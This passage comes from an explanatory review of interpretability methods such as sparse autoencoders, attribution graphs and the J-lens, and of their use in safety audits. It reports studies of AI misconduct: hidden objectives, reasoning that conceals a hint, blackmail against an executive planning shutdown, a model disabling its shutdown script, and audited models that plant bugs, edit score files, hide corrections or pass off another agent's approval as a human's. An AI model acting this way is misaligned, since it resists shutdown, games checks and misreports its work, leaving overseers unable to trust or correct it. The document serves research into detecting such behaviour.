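The audit also checked the tests against known answers, using 35 SAEs trained on synthetic activations. It also included an artificial "oracle" SAE that had 4,096 of the true features and their exact activations. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a deliberately biased classifier, for example on data where all the doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the SAE's gender features are removed. At the test's usual setting, the oracle scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) checks whether removing features damages one classifier and spares related ones. At its usual setting, TPP scores had almost no correlation with how well the SAEs recovered the true features. At larger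 settings, the scores fell as SAEs trained for longer. Chanin recommends abandoning both tests.

Probing did better, correlating with true recovery at up to 0.87. This is compatible with the frozen results, because a test can rank trained SAEs in roughly the right order and still give a random one a high score. Korznikov and colleagues also limit their conclusion, describing their work as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict against SAEs.

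### Shared benchmarks

SAEBench compares SAEs with one another. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares different kinds of method on the same models, tasks and counterfactual prompts. It has one track for finding circuits and another for finding variables.

In the circuit track, each method produces circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections to all of them. The main score is the area between the faithfulness curve and a perfect faithfulness of 1, so 0 is best. Randomly chosen circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75. A version of attribution patching that uses integrated gradients scored best overall, with 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2 Small and 0.22 on difficult science questions in Llama 3.1 8B. Information flow routes, a method that compares components' vectors without intervening, scored worse than random circuits in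 3 of 11 comparisons.

Exact patching of each connection gave inconsistent results. It was the best method for IOI in GPT-2 Small, with a score of 0.02 (lower is better), but it scored 0.49 on the same task in Qwen 2.5 0.5B, where an approximation scored 0.01. On an InterpBench-style IOI model with a known circuit, its AUROC was 0.28, worse than the 0.44 for random scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did poorly because they used fewer examples, since exact patching is slow, and because it tests each connection separately. The approximations that beat it also test each connection separately, so the shortage of examples seems the more likely cause.

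The variable track uses interchange intervention accuracy. In the addition task, one variable is whether to carry a 1. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, swapping in the source's carry should change the base's answer from 42 to 32. In the multiple-choice task, the variables are the position of the right answer and its letter. The table shows the percentage of successful swaps in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers.

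| Method | Answer letter | Answer position | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88 | 74 | 54 |
| Selected coordinates | 85 | 69 | 47 |
| Selected principal components | 84 | 72 | 37 |
| Selected SAE features | 74 | 55 | 38 |

The coordinates are those of the residual stream, and Mueller and colleagues call them neurons. They conclude that SAE features are no better than these coordinates, and here the SAE features were clearly worse. The ranking somewhat favours DAS, because DAS trains its directions on the same kind of swap that the benchmark scores, while the other methods used swaps only to choose among existing features. When only the best layer is counted, selected coordinates did slightly better than DAS on the answer letter, with 100 against 99 per cent. No method handled the carry well, and the best result in any layer was 65 per cent.

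*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) covers the latest published round of submissions, from November 2025, and reports that non-linear methods substantially improved results in the variable track. These results call for caution because Sutter and colleagues found that sufficiently flexible maps can align an algorithm even with an untrained network. MIB's private test set provides some protection, because its IOI prompts use names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

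AxBench is the relevant benchmark for steering. According to Chanin's summary, SAE steering did worse on it than both prompting and difference-in-means, the method that subtracts average activations. The summary also describes a study in which plain logistic regression beat classifiers built on SAE features, even with little data or noisy labels. Prompting is a sensible baseline for someone who wants to control a model, but its success is not evidence of where the model represents a concept.

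### Conclusions that hold across the designs

A good score on a standard measure is not enough to show that a method has found the right parts. This is one of the few conclusions that hold across all of these tests, since the compiled models tested circuits and most of the others tested features. Gupta and colleagues' first networks passed every swap despite having the wrong circuit, and three SAE designs explained two thirds of the variance while recovering almost none of the true features. On real activations, partly random SAEs came close to trained ones on several measures, and a perfect SAE ranked as mediocre on SCR.

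Supervised methods also beat SAEs in the synthetic tests, in MIB and in AxBench. But they need labels and can find only concepts that someone has thought to look for. An SAE might still be the better choice for an open-ended search if researchers then check the results with a supervised test or an intervention.

Trained SAEs explained more variance than random ones in all 30 comparisons and were usually better for probing and editing, which contradicts the stronger claim that they are no better than random ones. No SAE design or circuit-finding method was best on every test, although attribution patching with integrated gradients did well on both InterpBench and real models.

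## Use on large deployed models

Developers now use these tools on their own commercial models, partly to look for deception and other behaviour that ordinary tests might miss. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods are good enough for this. A developer can also prompt the model, read its transcripts or train a linear probe, so developers need to know what a tool for finding groups of neurons adds to these simpler methods.

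### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that contributed to a model's next token on one prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. They first trained a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles an SAE but learns to reproduce what the MLP blocks compute. Each of its 30 million features can feed directly into any later layer.

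The transcoder doesn't match the real model exactly, so the team added a correction for its errors on each prompt and copied the attention patterns from the real model's run. The team then calculated how strongly each feature contributed to later ones and removed the weak links. The resulting graph doesn't explain the corrections or the attention patterns.

They read texts that activated the remaining features and grouped related ones by hand into "supernodes". For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the supernodes included "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These are much like the neuron groups that Arora and colleagues found in Llama.

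The team chose the groups and labels before testing them on the real model. When they suppressed "Dallas", the "Texas" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" features taken from the same question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", which it would not do if it had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin. But the graph has direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut as well as the two-step route.

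Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic. Lindsey and colleagues held activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so any changes before that layer had to match the graph's direct effects. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

The researchers report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even these cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A graph with no sign of deception is weak evidence that the model isn't deceptive.

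### Written reasoning that hides a hint

In one case, the model's written reasoning misrepresented how it reached its answer. A user asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and mentioned having got 4 by hand. The model wrote a value for the cosine as if it had calculated it, but in the graph, that value came from dividing the user's 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for this division made the model less likely to write a value beginning with 0.8.

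Prompting revealed this, though reading the transcript would not have. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the user's suggested answer, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new suggestion. On an easier problem, the square root of 64, it always reached the right answer whatever the user suggested. The graph also showed the intermediate step, the division by 5. It couldn't show why the model attended to the hint, because the method holds the attention patterns fixed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns.

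### Detecting harmful requests

In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features help detect requests with harmful intent, comparing them with a simpler tool. They expected a probe that used only a few meaningful features to rely less on accidental patterns in its training data and so work better on unfamiliar prompts.

They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, and about 4,000 training prompts. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, text designed to get past a model's refusals. Some of the harmless ones quoted a harmful request but only asked, for example, how many words it contained. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and different ways of making harmless prompts look harmful.

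A linear probe on the residual stream had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on the final test. The best single sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 SAE features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

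The SAEs had also lost some relevant information. On familiar prompts, a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction did almost as well as one trained on the original activations, but its AUROC was 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts.

The linear probe was so close to perfect that the SAEs had little room to do better. Harmful intent may also be a poor test case, as Smith and colleagues suggest, because it might not be a simple combination of a few concepts. They say they would not have changed direction because of this experiment alone, but together with negative results from other groups, it led them to give SAE research a lower priority for the time being. They turned to other projects, such as studying models deliberately trained to deceive.

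SAEs did help the team find a fault in the data. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected this before the comparison, and the correction probably helped the linear probe too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods without SAEs could identify such faults about as well. Their post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes several early advantages for SAEs that disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

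### Concepts that a model could put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For every token in the vocabulary, the lens gives a direction in a middle layer that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later in the text. Finding these directions requires neither labels nor a trained dictionary.

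To find these directions, the team measured how a small change in the residual stream vector $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, affects the final layer's vectors at that token and later ones. They averaged this effect over tokens and 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

The model's output matrix $W_U$ converts final-layer vectors into token scores, so each row of $W_UJ_\ell$ is the direction for one token. Applying the lens to an activation gives a ranked list of tokens. An older method, the logit lens, applies $W_U$ without $J_\ell$ and works less well in earlier layers.

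Typically, about 25 of these directions are clearly active at once. The team defines the J-space as the set of points that can be made by adding together a few of these directions, each multiplied by a non-negative number. The J-space component of the activations accounts for at most 10 per cent of their variance.

To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers swapped the amounts of two of them. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens ranks "spider" highly in the middle layers, although the word isn't in the prompt or the answer. If the activation contains 3 units of the "spider" direction and 0.5 of "ant", the swap changes them to 0.5 and 3 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Swapping "spider" and "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the intended answer 54 per cent of the time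 in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The lens selects directions for their effect on output, so one would expect some of these swaps to work. The researchers therefore also built directions for the unspoken concepts without the lens, by subtracting average activations, and split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended on 61 per cent of 90 prompts, though it typically held only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. Swapping the remainder worked on 28 per cent, and on only 6 per cent when the researchers kept the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

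A swap adds something to the activation, so it could work by a route the model doesn't normally use. Removing what is already there is less prone to this problem. When the team removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token over a wide range of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero. Multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification were hardly affected, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the drop.

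But the model doesn't always use a concept that appears in the readout. The team gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages and replaced the direction for the passage's language with the direction for another language. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still wrote Spanish when asked to continue the passage. "Spanish" appeared in the readout at similar rates for both tasks. An auditor who finds "manipulation" in a readout can't assume that the concept influenced what the model did.

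### A model with a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a secret objective, then tested whether teams of auditors could discover it with either black-box access, which is limited to the model's answers, or white-box access, which includes its internals. The objective was to exploit biases in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. The model learned about these biases from fictional documents. It was rewarded for exploiting some of them and penalised for mentioning them. It also began exploiting others that it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

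Lindsey and colleagues trained a new transcoder on this model and found a feature that, in ordinary training text, was active almost only on descriptions of the biases. They then gave the model 100 short questions and statements. The feature was active on all 100 when they were formatted as a conversation with an assistant, but on only one without that format. They identified five more features that seemed related and suppressed the group.

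| Behaviour | Before suppression | After suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a rhyme about the poem it has just written | 48% | 12% |
| Adding advice to call 911 to an answer about law schools | 42% | 6% |
| Adding advice to vote to the same answer | 56% | 0% |
| One-word answer to the best soup ingredient | Chocolate | Vegetables |

Someone reading the transcripts would notice these odd additions but might not guess that they had a common cause. The experiment links them to one group of features. However, features that are active in every conversation might also contribute to additions unrelated to the biases. Suppressing other always-active features would test how specific the effect is. The chocolate answer also had a stronger route outside the group, so removing the group wouldn't remove everything the model had learned.

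The J-lens also showed a trace of the objective. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 tokens in the middle layers just before the model answered, even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in a comparison model without the objective, and the logit lens showed neither word.

In both studies, the researchers already knew the objective, so the results don't show that an auditor would have discovered it. The readouts were mostly words such as "chat", "assistant" and "bot", so an auditor might not have noticed "reward" and "bias" among them. An auditor with access to the training data could also have searched it for the fictional documents.

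A second deliberately misaligned model had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and words such as "fraud" and "secretly" ranked highly even on ordinary tasks. But these words were already prominent when the model had been trained only on documents about cheating and not yet rewarded for it. The readout might partly reflect the subject of those documents rather than an intention to cheat.

### Blackmail without the suspicion of a test

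In one safety test, changing the activations revealed behaviour that the ordinary test did not. The scenario gives the model access to a company's emails, and the model learns that an executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, but in 71 per cent of them it wrote that the situation was a test.

The researchers removed the J-lens directions for 28 tokens, such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", and repeated the test. In 3 per cent of runs, the model now wrote that it was being tested. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7 per cent), and in most of the others it still refused on ethical grounds.

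The transcripts had already shown that the model suspected a test, but not what it would do without that suspicion. The intervention does seem to help answer that question, because it is difficult to remove every clue by rewriting the prompt to make the scenario more realistic.

Still, the 7 per cent was measured with these directions removed, and nobody deploys the model that way, so it isn't an estimate of how often the model would attempt blackmail in real use. Some of the directions, such as "fake" and "sham", might also help the model judge dishonesty. Removing 28 unrelated but equally active directions would show how much of the change depends on the model's suspicion that it is being tested.

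### Audits before release

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also includes readouts from Anthropic's safety audits of two models. The first case in the table comes from an episode in Opus 4.5's system card, the safety report that accompanied the model. The others come from the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6.

| Model | What it did | Words in the readout |
|---|---|---|
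| Opus 4.5 | Ignored fabricated search results about Anthropic and reported invented research progress instead | Fake, injection, fraud |
| Opus 4.6 | Failed to find a software bug and decided to plant one | Panic, fake |
| Opus 4.6 | Edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system | Manipulation, realistic |
| Opus 4.6 | Replaced a tool's wrong result with the right one without saying so | Hiding, secret |
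| Opus 4.6 | Had another AI agent approve its action and presented the approval as a human's | Fake, fraud, unsafe |

In the Opus 4.6 cases, a complete transcript, including the model's actions, is enough to discover what it did. The readouts help determine whether the model represented its action as deceptive or had made a mistake. The Opus 4.5 case is harder to interpret from the transcript because the model might have overlooked the search results. The word "injection" suggests that it had classified them as a prompt injection, text planted to manipulate it.

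The evidence in these cases comes only from readouts, and the Spanish passages show that a word can be present without affecting the task. A stronger test would be to remove "fake" and check whether Opus 4.6 still planted the bug.

The team also tried using the lens to search many transcripts. They scored about 800 points in Opus 4.6 transcripts by how highly the lens ranked "fictional" and "simulation", and compared the scores with written descriptions that another method generated from activations. The AUROC of 0.85 measures agreement between the two interpretability methods, not accuracy, since nobody knows the right answers.

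Such a score would also produce many false alarms. The other method had flagged only 198 of roughly 94,000 points as showing unspoken awareness of a test. If a threshold selected 80 per cent of these and 25 per cent of the rest, only about one alarm in 150 would be correct.

### Training through the same representations

Anthropic's researchers also used the J-space to change a model's behaviour. They took unfinished transcripts of Haiku 4.5 at work, added a request to reflect, and trained the model to respond with ethical principles. They then tested it without asking it to reflect. In one test, the model had to report on a task in which an agent had invented a software bug. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 0 means openly admitting that the bug was invented and 1 means presenting it as real.

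The team then removed the J-lens directions for 176 tokens related to ethics and reflection that had become more active. The trained model's score rose to 0.22, while the same removal left the untrained model at 0.25. This is good evidence that most of the improvement depends on this group of directions, whereas the scores without the removal would have shown only that the training worked.

The evidence from a second test, on hidden deceptive instructions, is weaker. Training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing 63 directions from the trained model raised it to 0.23. But removing the same directions from the untrained model also raised its score, from 0.38 to 0.48, so some of the increase may not be specific to the training.

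### Who can check the results

Anthropic chose and reported all of these Claude cases, and outsiders can't repeat the interventions without access to the models' internals. They can test the J-lens on open models, and the Hugging Face post *J-Space* reproduces a small example on one. This supports the method but doesn't confirm the blackmail result or the audit readouts. Anthropic also invited outside experts to comment on the study. Their comments can identify weaknesses in the argument but don't replicate the results. According to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the experts included Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness had inspired much of the study.

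DeepMind's negative result is easier to check, because the model and the original SAEs are public. Kantamneni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on a wide range of datasets, although Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both studies.

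## What would count as understanding

Suppose a team finds a group of neurons and claims that it encodes Tuesday. Two people could accept all of the team's measurements and still disagree about whether the finding improves our understanding of the model, because one wants a mechanism and the other only wants reliable predictions. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that interpretability researchers need philosophers' help with such disagreements, since much interpretability work rests on unstated assumptions about explanation.

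### A mechanism with explanatory virtues

A mechanism is a structure that performs a function through its parts, what the parts do, and how they are organised. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, take this definition from the philosophers Bechtel and Abrahamsen. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four conditions for a valid explanation of this kind:

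- It is about the network itself, not about the system around it or the way a program samples words from it.
- It refers to things that really exist inside the network.
- It traces a continuous chain of causes that ends in the behaviour.
- It makes predictions that could turn out to be false.

A list of texts that activate the Tuesday group would fail the third condition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that a model has one ideal explanation, stated in terms of its own internal structure. Other explanations are faithful to the extent that their intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer, so matching the model's outputs is not enough.

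Valid explanations can conflict. Two teams once published inconsistent mechanisms for the same model on the same algorithmic task. In such cases, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, would prefer the explanation with more "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They give most weight to simplicity, to success on data that nobody had when the explanation was made, and to being hard to vary. An explanation $E$ is hard to vary if every small change to it lowers the score

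$$\log P(\text{data}\mid E)-k(E)$$

where $k(E)$ measures its complexity. Suppose the label "Tuesday" leaves some of the group's activity in sports reports unexplained. Changing the label to "Tuesday, or a match report" might improve the fit by 3 bits but take 10 more bits to state, so the score would fall by 7.

Another virtue is explaining several observations together, which they measure by

$$\log\frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i\mid E)}$$

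Suppose a model correctly names both the day after Tuesday and the day before it. One explanation is that a single group of neurons supplies both answers, and we think there is a 50 per cent chance that this group works. Both answers are then right or wrong together, so the probability that both are right is 0.5. If the answers were independent, it would be 0.25. The shared explanation therefore makes the two correct answers twice as likely, a gain of 1 bit. An explanation with an unrelated mechanism for each answer gains nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think circuit research does badly on this virtue because researchers usually study one circuit at a time.

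Some researchers favour compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a mathematical guarantee of the model's accuracy. Without an explanation, one can still prove the accuracy by running the model on every input. But if an explanation showed that the answer depends only on which of seven patterns a group of neurons takes, the proof might need to check only seven cases instead of thousands. Better explanations give shorter proofs or tighter guarantees. Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

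The main difficulty is that the best explanation may depend on which virtue is used to judge it. Even simplicity can be measured by counting an explanation's parts, by the length of its description or by the length of the shortest program that generates it, and these measures can produce three different rankings. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that nobody has settled which kind of simplicity matters, but reply that the virtues are reasons to prefer an explanation and can't prove it true. Researchers can still reject an explanation that is both less accurate and more complicated than its rival. But this wouldn't always leave only one explanation, and the small XOR networks had many that fitted perfectly.

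### An algorithm that the network carries out

Geiger and colleagues think an explanation should identify an algorithm that the network carries out, as defined by causal abstraction. Sutter and colleagues proved that, by this definition, almost any network carries out any algorithm for its task if researchers are allowed to redescribe its activations with any reversible map. The philosophers Putnam and Searle had raised a similar problem for the idea that physical objects perform computations.

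Geiger and colleagues accept the result and say that a network can implement an algorithm in this minimal sense without the algorithm explaining much. In their example, a circuit for the matching task with two pairs of objects computes the answer directly from all four objects. It also records whether the first pair matches, but never uses the record. With a suitable map, one can still describe the circuit as checking each pair and comparing the results. But changing the first pair's result in this description requires replacing two of the circuit's functions, not just one value.

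On this view, a good explanation predicts behaviour nobody has tested. A child who really checks each pair and compares the results should succeed with arrows as well as shapes. An artificial map gives no reason to expect this, because it may not fit new inputs. Geiger and colleagues therefore look for variables that are "native" to the way the network works. They cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would perform on altered versions of a task.

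They also set three conditions for calling something a representation. It must carry information about a property, the system must use that information, and the representation must be able to be wrong. If a model reads "the day after Monday" and its weekday group takes the pattern for Wednesday, we would naturally say that the group misrepresents the day. But someone could always write a more complicated algorithm that includes this mistake and fits the network exactly. Calling it a mistake therefore means preferring the simpler algorithm, even though it fits the network less accurately.

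One can object that "native" has no clear test. Geiger and colleagues reply that the right restriction on maps depends on the kind of system, the task and what we want to explain, so a general rule is unlikely. This makes their account hard to apply in advance, because a researcher would have to pick a restriction, fit the map, and then use new inputs to find out whether the choice was good.

### Prediction and control on useful tasks

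Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind once aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the team now judges its work by "proxy tasks", measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for problems expected in future ones. The team spent much of 2024 improving SAEs, largely by lowering reconstruction error, and later found that it couldn't say how useful a lower error was.

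Their main example is Anthropic's pre-release audit of Sonnet 4.5. As in the blackmail test, the model seemed to behave well because it suspected it was being tested. Subtracting a steering vector for this suspicion raised the rate of misaligned behaviour from 0 to about 8 per cent. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Although the auditors understood the model very incompletely, they made the test informative again.

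In another case, Google DeepMind researchers studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish its maths problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This explanation led to a correct prediction, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi wouldn't count it as mechanistic, because the researchers reached and tested it without looking inside the model.

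The team wants researchers to test understanding with predictions that could fail, preferably about the model's behaviour, rather than abandon it as a goal. In their view, an SAE feature with a plausible label and some causal effect is weaker evidence than a vector that was built from prompts about testing and increases blackmail when used for steering.

The most serious objection is that a method can succeed at a task for reasons nobody knows, then fail without warning when conditions change. Google DeepMind itself gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. Its answer is to keep looking for ways the task differs from the real problem, and to test on different kinds of data. This is reasonable, but it brings back much of what the first two positions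 demand, because choosing the right new test requires some idea of how the method works.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. Another replied that most progress comes in small steps. They disagree about how to choose research projects, and either could be right no matter what counts as understanding.

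### Doubts about the aim

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understood completely. The chip, used in the Apple I and other early computers, has 3,510 transistors. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and changes its stored values or sends them to an arithmetic unit. Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring diagram and a simulation that let them record or disable any transistor. They wanted to see whether standard neuroscience methods would lead to anything like the engineers' account of how the chip works.

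In one experiment, they disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the chip could still start three video games. Disabling 1,565 of them had no effect, and disabling 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 each stopped one or two games. Some stopped only Donkey Kong, but calling these "Donkey Kong transistors" would be badly misleading, because they carry out simple operations, such as addition, that this game needs and the others happen not to.

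The same mistake is possible with neurons. If removing a group stops a model from naming Tuesday, the group might have a more general function, such as copying any date from earlier in the text. Jonas and Kording point out that their experiment would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation instead of running whole games. Patching between matched prompts comes closer to this. They don't think such systems are impossible to understand, and they recommend testing methods on systems whose workings are already known, which interpretability researchers now do.

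In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott compare AI models to the weather, which nobody predicts by tracing molecules. They argue that because a model's weights take up terabytes, an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out almost everything, including rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also describe a decade of methods that raised hopes and then disappointed. They prefer representation engineering, which identifies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons without tracing the mechanism.

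Their argument challenges what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the assumption that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe it as a conjecture and say their whole project is intractable if it is false.

The argument from size is less convincing for a single behaviour, because an account of how a model handles weekdays doesn't have to describe the rest of the model. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, add that a useful theory shouldn't describe everything, just as a map the size of the world would be useless. They expect laws about training and the average properties of networks, and they compare these laws to physics and interpretability to biology. These replies don't answer the argument from rare cases, because a good account of average behaviour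 may still miss a rare deception.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim that the returns have been almost nonexistent looks too strong after the audits of Claude. But the Sonnet 4.5 result supports their preference, because it came from a steering vector. Researchers still have to label such a vector, for example as "this is a test", and that label needs as much testing as one for a group of neurons.

### Where the positions part

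| | Is there one right explanation? | Must it cover the whole behaviour? | Is successful steering evidence of understanding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | Ideally, yes | As much as simplicity allows | Only within a causal account |
| Geiger and colleagues | No | It should extend to untested cases | It shows control, but a good explanation needs more |
| Google DeepMind | They don't require one | No | Yes, if a hypothesis predicted the result |
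| Hendrycks and Hiscott | Perhaps none that people can grasp | Yes, including rare cases | No, but it is valuable anyway |
| Jonas and Kording | Several, at different levels | No, it can ignore single transistors | Knowing which parts matter is only a start |

Whether an explanation is unique matters less in practice than it seems to. Two explanations that make the same predictions can both be useful. If they make different predictions, researchers can choose between them by experiment, but they first have to find inputs on which the two differ.

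How much of a model an explanation must cover is a more practical disagreement, because the answer depends on the purpose. According to the summary of Rob Wiblin's 2025 interview with Nanda, identifying 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time should help, provided other techniques fill the gaps. That seems right for debugging, but this level of coverage would be much less reassuring for ruling out deception, since the relevant concept might be among those missed.

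Steering is evidence of understanding only to the extent that the hypothesis predicted something specific. In the work on Sonnet 4.5, several vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested, but did not lead it to commit blackmail. All had the intended effect on what the model wrote, so that effect alone couldn't show what each had changed inside the model.

### Testing the claim that a group encodes Tuesday

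None of these authors gives a checklist for a single group of neurons, but their requirements suggest eight tests, which the table lists roughly in order of difficulty. The table labels Ayonrinde and Jaburi's position "mechanism", Geiger and colleagues' position "algorithm", and Google DeepMind's position "usefulness".

| The group must be | Deciding experiment | Required by |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Predict from its activations whether an unseen text concerns Tuesday | Mechanism, algorithm; usefulness, for a monitor |
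| Selective | Repeat with other weekdays and with ordinary text | Mechanism; usefulness, for a monitor |
| Necessary | Replace its activations in a Tuesday prompt with those from a Friday prompt | Mechanism, algorithm |
| Sufficient | Put its Tuesday activations into a Friday prompt | Algorithm; usefulness, for control |
| Effective by a natural route | Patch the whole layer and clamp later neurons | Mechanism, algorithm |
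| Valid on new inputs | Repeat with wordings and languages left out of the search | All, including the sceptics |
| Better than its rivals | Compare with random groups and simpler methods | Mechanism, usefulness, sceptics |
| Predictive | Record a prediction about untested behaviour, then check it | All, including the sceptics |

A test of whether Tuesday can be read from Shafran and colleagues' Tuesday group in GPT-2 Large should include texts that identify the day without naming it, such as "the day after Monday". Otherwise, a group that responds only to the word "Tuesday" would pass.

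Testing selectivity requires harder comparisons than texts on unrelated topics. The group must distinguish Tuesday from Monday and Wednesday. It must also be almost always inactive on ordinary text, where Tuesday comes up so rarely that even a low false-alarm rate would produce more false alarms than correct detections. Someone who only wants a monitor could skip the interventions and go straight to testing the group on new inputs and comparing it with rival methods, because a monitor can work even if the model never uses the group.

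To test whether the group is necessary, one could use the prompt "Today is Tuesday, so tomorrow is", after checking that the model normally answers "Wednesday". If the group is necessary, replacing its activations with those from the Friday version should remove that answer. If the neurons are all in one layer, the model may well still answer "Wednesday", because the day can also reach later layers through the residual stream. That result would be evidence against the claim that the model depends on this group, but weaker evidence against the claim that the group encodes Tuesday, since the group could hold one of several copies of that information. Replacing the suspected copies as well would show whether the group and those copies are jointly necessary.

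In the sufficiency test, putting the Tuesday activations into the Friday prompt should change the answer from "Saturday" to "Wednesday". A group that only promotes the word "Tuesday" would make the model answer "Tuesday". Shafran and colleagues' steering result can't distinguish these possibilities, because their prompt didn't require the model to work anything out from the day. With seven days there are 42 possible swaps, and a patch that did nothing would fail all of them. The same swaps should also change the model's answer when the prompt asks what day it was yesterday.

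If a swap works, the whole-layer patch and the clamping test can sometimes, but not always, reveal whether it worked through an unnatural route. An unnatural route would undermine the claim for anyone who thinks understanding requires knowing the mechanism or algorithm, but not necessarily for someone who only wants control.

New inputs should differ in kind from those used to find the group, for example timetables, dialogue or French sentences with "mardi". Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a neuron in BERT that responded most strongly to sentences with one clear theme in one dataset and a different theme in another. In Chinchilla, researchers spent months finding a group of components for one task, but the components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. A group that fails on French might still encode Tuesday in English sentences, and its label should then be limited to English.

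The random groups used for comparison should have the same number of neurons and similar activity, and researchers should also run the same search on a model with random weights. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter to a model, hardly changed when researchers randomised some of the model's layers. The simpler alternatives to compare include the best single neuron and a difference-in-means direction. Researchers should also test the group's exact membership. If they can swap half the neurons for others without making any result worse, there is little reason to call this particular set the Tuesday group.

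The model's mistakes are a good source of behaviour that nobody has predicted. Suppose the model sometimes answers "Thursday" when asked for the day after Tuesday. If the weekday groups represent the current day, they should show Wednesday's pattern in those cases, and replacing that pattern with Tuesday's should correct the answer. If they show Tuesday's pattern, the mistake probably arises later. This experiment also tests Geiger and colleagues' condition that a representation can be wrong.

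Some researchers would also like explanations to predict the results of further training. For example, one could train the model on the fact that a certain museum closes on Tuesdays, always using the word "Tuesday". If the model connects this fact to the group of neurons that represents Tuesday, it should also say that the museum is closed on "the day after Monday", a phrase that never appeared in this training.
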